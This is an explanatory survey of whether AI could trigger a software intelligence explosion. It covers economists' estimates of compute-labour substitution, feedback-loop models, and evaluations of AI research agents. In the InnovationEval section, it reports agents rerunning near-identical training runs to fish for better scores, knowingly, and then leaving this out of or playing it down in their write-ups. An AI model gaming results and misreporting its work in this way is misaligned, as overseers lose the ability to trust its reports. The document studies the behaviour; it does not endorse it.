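AutomatedCorp is an imaginary company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If so, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, since the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why the benefits of better labour stop at the present human level.

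Several things could explain why SlowCorp might lose more than AutomatedCorp gains. Human teams lose much of a one-week project to getting started. A few brilliant people may produce most of the good ideas, so SlowCorp would lose something essential while AutomatedCorp would gain more of what NormalCorp already had. A company may also have balanced its labour and compute sensibly, like a farmer with the right amount of water for the land. A hundredth of the water would ruin most of the crop, but a hundred times as much would hardly help. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this balance matters much, because AI researchers have worked with very different amounts of compute since 2012.

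The comparison still relies on intuition, and it barely accounts for computing time. AutomatedCorp's researchers have 50 years to think, but their chips run for only one year. A month-long training run would feel to them like more than four years. They could work on other things in the meantime, but not on ideas that depended on the result.

Even so, making researchers think faster should help more than increasing their number by the same factor. Extra researchers repeat one another's work, and some have to wait for a colleague to finish an earlier step, while a researcher who thinks faster finishes each step sooner. Economists estimate σ from firms with more or fewer workers. No firm has been able to hire people who think 30 times as fast, so these estimates contain almost no information about the benefit of faster thinking.

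Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, gives rough estimates of the effects of faster thinking and of more researchers. In their model, research speed rises with the square root of cognitive labour, so making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds up software progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5 times. Employing 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8 times, because the model discounts parallel effort. Together, the two changes speed it up by about 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose the exponents that produce these figures, so the figures illustrate the argument but don't test it.

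Better judgement may be worth even more. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would advance if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. That is slightly more than the speed-up from unlimited labour under the manufacturing value of ρ, and it comes from differences among existing people. However, eight guesses are weak evidence, and some top researchers may look better than they are because companies give them more chips.

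### When one improvement speeds up the next

A company could make research 15 times faster, but the speedup could then shrink as good ideas became harder to find. For an intelligence explosion to occur, better software must add enough research labour to overcome that difficulty.

Eth and Davidson explain the condition with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers will need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers will need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

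Now suppose the second doubling requires only three papers and each later one requires 1.5 times as many as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and the third just over a month. If the pattern continued, software would become infinitely efficient eight months after the start, though in reality physical limits would intervene at some point. The two outcomes differ because the workforce doubles each time, while the number of papers needed triples in the first case and grows by only half in the second.

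Eth and Davidson summarise this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson think that new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run raise r for AI as a whole to between 1 and 4.

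Researchers' compute grew rapidly over the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the added chips. Allowing for this, Eth and Davidson lower their range to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate with fixed hardware.

Training time is another obstacle. Eth and Davidson suggest that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. With a 30-fold gain, it could cut the length of a run to a third and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. If every generation trained faster than the last, training time would delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

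Software could also improve quickly without an explosion. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each doubling would take about 35 percent longer than the one before, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden use the same ideas to forecast how much progress an explosion would bring. Their simulations start when a company has the AI workforce that Forethought's interviewees had imagined, with 900 times the cognitive labour, and keep the company's compute fixed from then on. They give about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. For comparison, getting from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years.

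A "year of progress" here includes the gains companies normally get from buying more compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so the simulated company needs six years' worth of software improvements to make three years of overall progress.

The initial speed-up of software progress affects these forecasts most. Davidson and Houlden set it between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Several of their estimates were higher, including 10 and 28 from two ways of questioning the five interviewees and 15 from their own formula. They chose a lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

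A simple calculation shows how much this assumption contributes. If software progress kept its initial speed for a year, the company would need a sixfold speed-up to make three years of overall progress in that time, and a 20-fold speed-up to make ten. The table compares the probability of speed-ups that large, based on Davidson and Houlden's range, with the results of their full model.

| Progress | Full model | Initial speed held constant |
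|---|---|---|
| 3 years in 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Removing the feedback from better AI to faster research barely changes the headline forecasts, because in the full model the cases where progress accelerates roughly cancel out those where it slows. Feedback makes a large difference only to the chance of a short, intense burst. Someone who expects abundant AI labour to make software progress only three times faster at the start should therefore put the chance of three years of progress in one year well below 60 percent.

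Davidson and Houlden use a median of 1.2 for r. They start with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, double it because a more capable AI is worth more than an extra copy, and raise it again to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it because hardware is fixed and ideas get harder to find. Without the doubling, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would typically slow down. They also have to guess how much room for improvement remains. Their range is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate, based partly on how much more efficiently people learn than AI systems do, and they call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

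Two further assumptions favour intelligence. The model sets σ to 1, which rules out a ceiling. Davidson, in his essay on bottlenecks, calls that value probably a bit too high. The simulated company also never pauses to understand its new systems, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. A two-week interruption like OpenAI's in July 2026 would take up more than a tenth of a four-month burst.

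However, a real company would probably keep adding chips, which would speed up progress further. Even so, Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI researchers discover a fundamentally different way of building AI.

### Cells, patients and buildings

The case is much weaker outside AI research, because most of its arguments depend on experiments being software. A better training algorithm lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, but it does not make cells divide faster. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, whereas biologists have no comparable curve for predicting results in patients from results in mice. Doctors can stop a trial early if a drug clearly fails, but they have to wait to see its long-term effects. Even if an engineer with excellent judgement designs a better chip factory, builders still have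 to construct all of it. Choosing and designing experiments better would help in any field, but it would not remove these waits.

A software intelligence explosion could produce AI systems that think very quickly but have little experience of chemistry or medicine, because they would have practised mainly on AI research. Davidson expects them to catch up fast, because they would need fewer examples than a person and every copy could learn from what the others had seen. Any examples not already in the scientific record would have to come from laboratories, and the systems would get them only as fast as the laboratories could produce them.

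## The case that the limit moves from stage to stage

Some researchers think the limit on research speed varies by field and changes over time, so neither intelligence nor experiments is the limit in general. When AI speeds up one stage of research, the slowest remaining stage sets the pace, so generating ideas faster may only lengthen the queue for the laboratory. The slow stage can speed up later too, if someone finds a way round the delay.

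### What more intelligence is worth

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five such limiting factors.

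| Factor | Amodei's example | How intelligence might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | New methods that replace animals with cell cultures |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories without more accelerator data | Faster construction of a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems defy long-range prediction | Very little |
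| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, and people's habits | Better-run trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Chips can hold only so many transistors | Not at all |

Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less later, as AI finds ways round them. The essay's main example is biology, Amodei's former field. Amodei estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress. Amodei thinks more talent could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold, because a few people make most of them, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it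 to edit genes in general.

Amodei therefore predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

The CRISPR story is good evidence that biologists can overlook a valuable idea for decades. It doesn't show how many such ideas remain, or how long laboratories would need to turn each into a working tool. Amodei also doesn't estimate how quickly each limiting factor would ease, although the forecast depends on it.

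### How much of the work AI can take over

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) turns Amodei's question into a model. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones who wrote about weak links), treats research as a large set of tasks. In his model, progress depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold everything back.

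Suppose that bottlenecks are as strong as in Amdahl's law, and that a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and the rest on people. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would make it 1.5 times as fast. The rest comes from taking the money no longer needed for machines and spending it on people, who are now the bottleneck. This buys 1.5 times as much of their work.

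AI speeds up research far more by taking over more tasks than by doing the same tasks better. Even infinitely capable AI could speed up research at most 4 times if it took over a quarter of what human researchers now do, 9 times if it took over half, and 225 times if it took over 90 percent. The tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology would therefore require AI to take over slightly more than half of researchers' work, however capable it was. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that either controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, but people would still do the manual work in the second case.

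The model also explains why AI could speed up some fields more than others. In pure mathematics or software, where nearly every task is cognitive, a superintelligent system could speed up progress enormously. It might speed up drug development much less. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made radical gains on one important task, but Jones argues that it has done little to speed up drug design as a whole, because so many other steps remain.

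Jones bases the strength of the bottlenecks partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at how different people's contributions combine, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. Jones also assumes that money can buy more of whatever is scarce, which is true of technicians but not of the time a mouse takes to age.

### A loop with several weak points

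Amodei discusses AI that builds better AI only in a footnote. He thinks it will probably happen, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effect. Cunningham and colleagues model the process in detail. Better algorithms let a company train more capable AI on the same chips, and more capable AI helps find still better algorithms. Past discoveries also directly make new ones easier or, more often, harder to find.

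Each step in the loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its result changes when its input rises by 1 percent. (This is different from the elasticity of substitution.) With people and chips held fixed, algorithmic progress accelerates if

(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on new discoveries) > 1

Suppose, using invented numbers, that improving algorithms by 1 percent directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent. It also makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.25 percent. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.9, which is below 1, so percentage growth slows. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.25 percent rose to 0.35 percent, the total would be 1.1 and percentage growth would speed up.

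A shortage at any point in the loop can bring the total back below 1:

- **Labour.** If AI agents lack the judgement to choose good research questions, human attention runs short.
- **Experiment compute.** If more capable AI needs more experiments to be useful, the number of chips available for testing limits it.
- **Inference compute.** A company may have an excellent AI researcher but too few chips to run many copies.
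- **Data.** Models may need examples that better algorithms can't replace. Researchers disagree about this: some find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, while others argue that most of it consists of better data.
- **Training compute.** Algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, so a company that stopped adding chips might run out of methods it could use.

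Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

Because these strengths change, a company could meet the condition for a year and then fall short, or fall short at first and meet it later. More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to ease some of the shortages, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic feedback loops to work more slowly than the one inside AI research.

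### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of model training sooner than others. Suppose that training requires two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the efficiency of the whole, A, is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Each part initially needs 1 unit of resources, so the whole needs 2. If AI makes the second part ten times as efficient, that part needs only 0.1 units and the total falls to 1.1, making the whole about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second part needed no resources, the first would still need 1 unit, so improving the second part alone can't more than double the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited burst of improvement a growth spurt.

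At the start, improving either part by 1 percent makes the whole about 0.5 percent more efficient. After the tenfold gain, another 1 percent on the second part adds only 0.09 percent, while 1 percent on the first adds 0.91 percent. If AI then made the first part ten times as efficient too, the whole would become another 5.5 times as efficient. This second tenfold gain would multiply overall efficiency by three times as much as the first did, because it improves the part that now limits the whole.

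A spurt can also end because a part approaches its maximum possible performance. Code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential can at most double in efficiency, whereas some other algorithms have already improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

A slowdown is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit, since progress might resume once AI can improve the part of the research process that is holding it back. But the theory is hard to refute, because it can explain either a slowdown or an acceleration after it happens. To test the theory, someone has to predict which part AI will fail to improve.

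### Fifteen percent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

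The estimate assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, and that tripling the effort therefore triples the efficiency. Across existing models, tripling training compute is associated with a gain of about seven ECI points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort again. That requires research productivity to rise by about 15 percent per point, or about 17 percent if the gains compound.

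For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff later estimated that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

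The 9 percent may well be too high, because it relies on the staff's own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an exaggeration. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that on one straightforward reading of that estimate, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The post considers this very unlikely.

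The staff's figure also concerns people's productivity, but research effort depends on chips too. If labour and compute had equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, a fourfold gain in labour would double research effort, and the 9 percent would fall to about 4 percent. The fourfold gain and the 16 points also refer to different models.

Other uncertainties could reverse the result. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which includes every stage of training, puts the improvement at tenfold a year. That figure would lower the threshold to between 7 and 8 percent, below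 the observed 9.

The calibration dates from September 2026, so it could not include a later assessment by the non-profit AI evaluator METR of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

In a later model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the outcome is also close to the dividing line. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per chip on those tasks. Whichever improves more slowly limits the pace of research. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks.

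In simulations that varied the inputs across published estimates, progress accelerated in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency was the slower of the two in 80 percent. The 49 percent depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a forecast. The model also leaves out experiment compute, and a shortage of it could prevent acceleration even in the cases where the model produces it.

### Why easily checked work speeds up first

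Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to make the biggest early gains where an idea can be checked quickly and with little compute. Making a trained model run faster is an example, because a program can time the result at once. An AI agent can therefore try hundreds of ideas and keep the few that work. Designing a new network architecture is harder, since a promising design may fail at full scale. When each test uses a large cluster for weeks, the agent has to predict which ideas are worth testing.

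*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent adjust the training of a small language model. Over roughly two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. The agent could try so many changes because each trial took only about five minutes on one chip. If each trial had taken 56 days, as training the large Olmo 3 model did, 700 trials in a row would have taken more than a century.

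The successful changes were mostly small adjustments to settings. In a public competition to train a model to GPT-2's level as quickly as possible, people made some deeper improvements, including Muon, a new method for updating a network during training, which cut the time by 21 percent. Two changes from AI systems saved only about 1 percent each.

Cunningham and Shetty compare the agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If the robot can reach a share λ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

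λe^(−h−a) + (1 − λ)e^(−h)

where h and a are the amounts of picking by humans and robots. With λ = 0.6 and no human help, 40 percent of the apples remain however many robots work, because extra robots only clear the low branches sooner. A more capable model reaches higher and can start picking again. Until it arrives, the limit on further progress is the time of people who can reach the top.

A later METR test on the same kind of problem fits this pattern. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. These results come from models of early and mid-2026 and are not evidence that stronger models' gains would stop at the same level.

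In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a 2025 draft, Cunningham argues that the value of AI depends on whether a problem has structure, as well as on how cheaply ideas can be tested. If knowing that one idea works doesn't help predict whether similar ideas will, only testing can find the good ones, and intelligence doesn't help. If there is a pattern, a good reasoner can work out from a few results where to look next. A field can therefore benefit from AI if it has either learnable patterns or cheap tests, and a field with neither would gain least. In biology, where tests are expensive, much would depend on the patterns AI could find in data that laboratories have already collected.

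This uneven progress could lead to what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. Much of the work of improving algorithms is easy to check, so AI could rapidly get better at it, and at mathematics and coding, without improving nearly as fast at messier work such as running a company or a clinical trial. The acceleration could still spread if, for example, an AI system built to raise benchmark scores found a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help most in fields where each example is expensive.

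## Can better judgement replace computing power for experiments?

Both sides of the argument over a software intelligence explosion accept that AI research needs experiments, but they disagree about how far better thinking can make up for running fewer of them. Economists have tried to answer this by studying how AI companies' purchases changed with prices. More recently, evaluators have given AI agents a fixed budget and compared their results with those of human researchers.

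### What companies' purchases reveal

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* contains the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, for AI companies. Whitfill and Wu reason that a company's purchases show how easily it can replace one input with another. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more companies shifted their mix of the two towards compute in response, the better a replacement for researchers it must be.

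For a company that keeps its costs as low as it can, the constant-elasticity formula implies

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where E is experiment compute, L is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of renting compute. Whitfill and Wu can therefore plot one ratio against the other and read σ from the slope of the line.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu took wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where they could, and filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They set r to the rental price of the chips each company was probably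 using.

None of the four companies publishes how much compute it uses for experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated it by assuming that experiments used one third as much compute as went into each company's major models. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year.

This baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When compute got cheaper, companies bought much more of it per employee. Compute and labour therefore look like good substitutes, which would mean there is no ceiling on the speed of research.

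### Why one assumption reverses the result

The baseline model treats all compute alike. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those experiments need more compute as the models grow. In a second model, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, which is proportional to E/T, where T is the compute used to train the company's released models. The equation gains a term:

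ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and near-frontier experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more of these experiments.

An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per employee. Because 100 is 10 squared, σ is 2.

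Now suppose that the company's largest models have also grown 100-fold. It can run exactly as many near-frontier experiments per employee as before. Each experiment takes 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The company has not cut back on experiments despite this tenfold price rise, which means it could not replace them with anything else, and σ is 0.

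Similarly, in the real data, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, which is what buyers do when they can substitute it for something else. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive over the same years, and buyers who spend a growing share of their money on something as its price rises usually have no substitute for it.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different parts of the data and with a different calculation of compute prices.

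| Data used | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The estimates in the second column stay at or below zero throughout, while those in the first column are less stable. With different compute prices, σ in the first column drops below 1, so even the baseline model would imply a ceiling on speed. With equal weights on labour and compute, though, that ceiling would be about 325 times today's speed, which is too high to matter much.

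Whether a software intelligence explosion is plausible depends on which column is right. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion would require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that human researchers could set one off without AI. They consider that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The second model uses the number of near-frontier experiments, E/T, but Whitfill and Wu set E at one third of T, so this number is the same for every company in every year. T also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, so the estimate depends only on headcounts. A σ near zero then means that companies with a given amount of training compute employed about the same number of people whether labour was relatively cheap or expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge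 that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

### Where research compute goes

Spending figures suggest that the assumed ratio is far too low, at least for OpenAI. Final training runs took only about $500 million of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI spent on research-and-development compute in 2024. The rest was about nine times the cost of the final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of that cost.

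If the error were the same every year, it would be absorbed into the constant and leave σ unchanged, but a change in the ratio would affect σ. The ratio can at least differ between companies, since it is only about three and a half for MiniMax, according to Denain and Wu's figures. The second model needs such figures for one company over several years, and nobody has published them.

The 90 percent also gives a rough idea of how much compute perfect judgement could save. A team that knew in advance which methods would work could skip the exploration and train OpenAI's 2024 models with roughly a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI makes the related point that competitors can copy a leading model cheaply once they have learned what works. The actual saving would be smaller, because some of the 90 percent went to things that foresight can't replace, such as generating training data. But the saving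 would apply to one generation of models, and a company could spend the freed compute on the next.

### Methods whose value appears at scale

Whether researchers need near-frontier experiments depends on the AI methods being tested, so it can't be determined from budgets. If the benefits of every good method were visible in a small model, researchers could do nearly all their testing with little computing power.

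An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that figure to particular inventions. They took a small language model with modern components, swapped one component at a time for its older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for inventions they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

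Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help large models more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend is extended to the training budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to an early form of transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352.

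Another improvement, a better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more text, made training 3.7 times as efficient at that scale, and the remaining inventions added a further factor of 2.6. All the improvements combined make training about 3,360 times as efficient. The two that depend on scale account for 88 percent of that gain, measured logarithmically.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could make good methods harder to discover as well as less useful. The history of the second improvement supports this. In 2020, researchers studying how to divide compute between model size and training text recommended too little text. Later studies attributed the error partly to the small size of the models they had used. But these studies also found that the researchers had left some parameters out of their count and used an unsuitable setting at the start of training.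 More careful thinking could have caught both mistakes without a larger model.

The transformer also looked promising without a large experiment, beating the LSTM about eightfold in a tiny model. A team testing at that scale would have underestimated it but still adopted it. Gundlach and colleagues detected its advantage growing with model size using models that are tiny by current standards, although they already knew which design had won. A method that harms small models but helps large ones would be much harder to find. They raise that possibility but give no example.

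Their findings also complicate the record of software progress that both sides use. Suppose a company trains the same modern design every year with more compute and invents nothing. Its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow, but would not grow at all when measured against a standard transformer. Some of the past progress that economists credit to researchers may therefore have come from more compute.

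The figure of 352 relies on a long extrapolation and is sensitive to how well the LSTM was tuned. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. Still, the study makes the near-frontier model more believable than the budget data alone do. Large experiments have mattered for learning how good the best methods are, though perhaps less for noticing those methods in the first place.

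### Measuring judgement with the compute held fixed

A company's purchases reflect how many people it employs, but they are weak evidence of how well those people choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested that ability separately in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight AI research problems with no published solution, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. In a sample problem left out of the test, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages.

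The model being tested acts as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, a separate AI programmer runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia AI chip), and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the same job with the same AI programmer. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard against which the models were measured.

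The main measure is how much chip time the model and the human experts need to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the best human attempts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123.

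Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled every 14.6 months and has not accelerated.

In the constant-elasticity formula, this kind of judgement works like extra experiment compute, so it raises the ceiling on research speed. If a company could apply a 2.3-fold gain to all its experiments, a ceiling of 5.7 times today's speed would rise to about 13 times. This directly supports Davidson's argument that better researchers get more from the same chips.

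Jaffe and Sherburn also varied the amount of thinking without changing the experiment budget. They made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep working while its experiments ran instead of waiting for the results. It read more widely, predicted results in advance and set rules for stopping bad runs early. Its experiments became 1.38 times as efficient, and the total cost of an attempt rose by 53 percent. The interval for that efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance, but efficiency also rose as the same model did more thinking at its ordinary settings.

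A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a crude forecast, which assumes each score will match the last one, and those of a perfect forecast, which would still have some error because training is partly random. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap between those two forecasts by about October 2030.

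These results come from conditions that favour judgement. Every experiment fits on one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the problems, which is closer to ordinary research, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The experts had been able to see their scores, and with only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

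The models succeeded by combining and adapting known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts, and it found no new component in any of them. But the human experts invented nothing new in their submissions either, so the problems may not have required invention, or 40 hours of chip time may not have been enough for it.

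Better judgement could also strengthen the feedback loop in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's strength at about 9 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below the 15 percent it would need to sustain itself, but their model did not include better choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn find that choosing experiments better makes each chip about 15 percent more productive per point, which doubles its productivity every 4.6 points.

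Together, the two effects would sustain the acceleration for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If people still received a third of the money, the two effects would sustain it for only about half of those values, and for none of them if experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that efficiency grows as fast on a company's large clusters as on a single chip.

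### Three thousand hours and no new method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), gave agents a harder task than TasteVal and 75 times as much GPU time. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method or had access to the internet.

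Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved, on a generous reading, 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch AI compared scores after similar lengths of time.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method look better by chance. Their reasoning records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up left out its own.

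More chips would probably not have solved this, because the agents were using some of the compute they had to produce misleading results. Newer models that had evidently learned about the human method in training still failed to match it, so the idea was not all the agents lacked. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

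The comparison is hard on the agents because Epoch AI chose a human invention that was already known to work. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably also fail to find something as good. The comparison also covers only one invention, so it can't show how often agents would succeed on others.

More recent models still have trouble improving AI by themselves. In Yi and Gosai (2026), *Introducing RSI Bench*, agents start from a working solution to each of 45 AI research tasks and try to close the gap to a perfect score, such as zero error. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7 percent of the gap on average. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. A perfect score may be out of reach for anyone, so these low percentages don't mean that people would do better.

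### Good experiments and rejected papers

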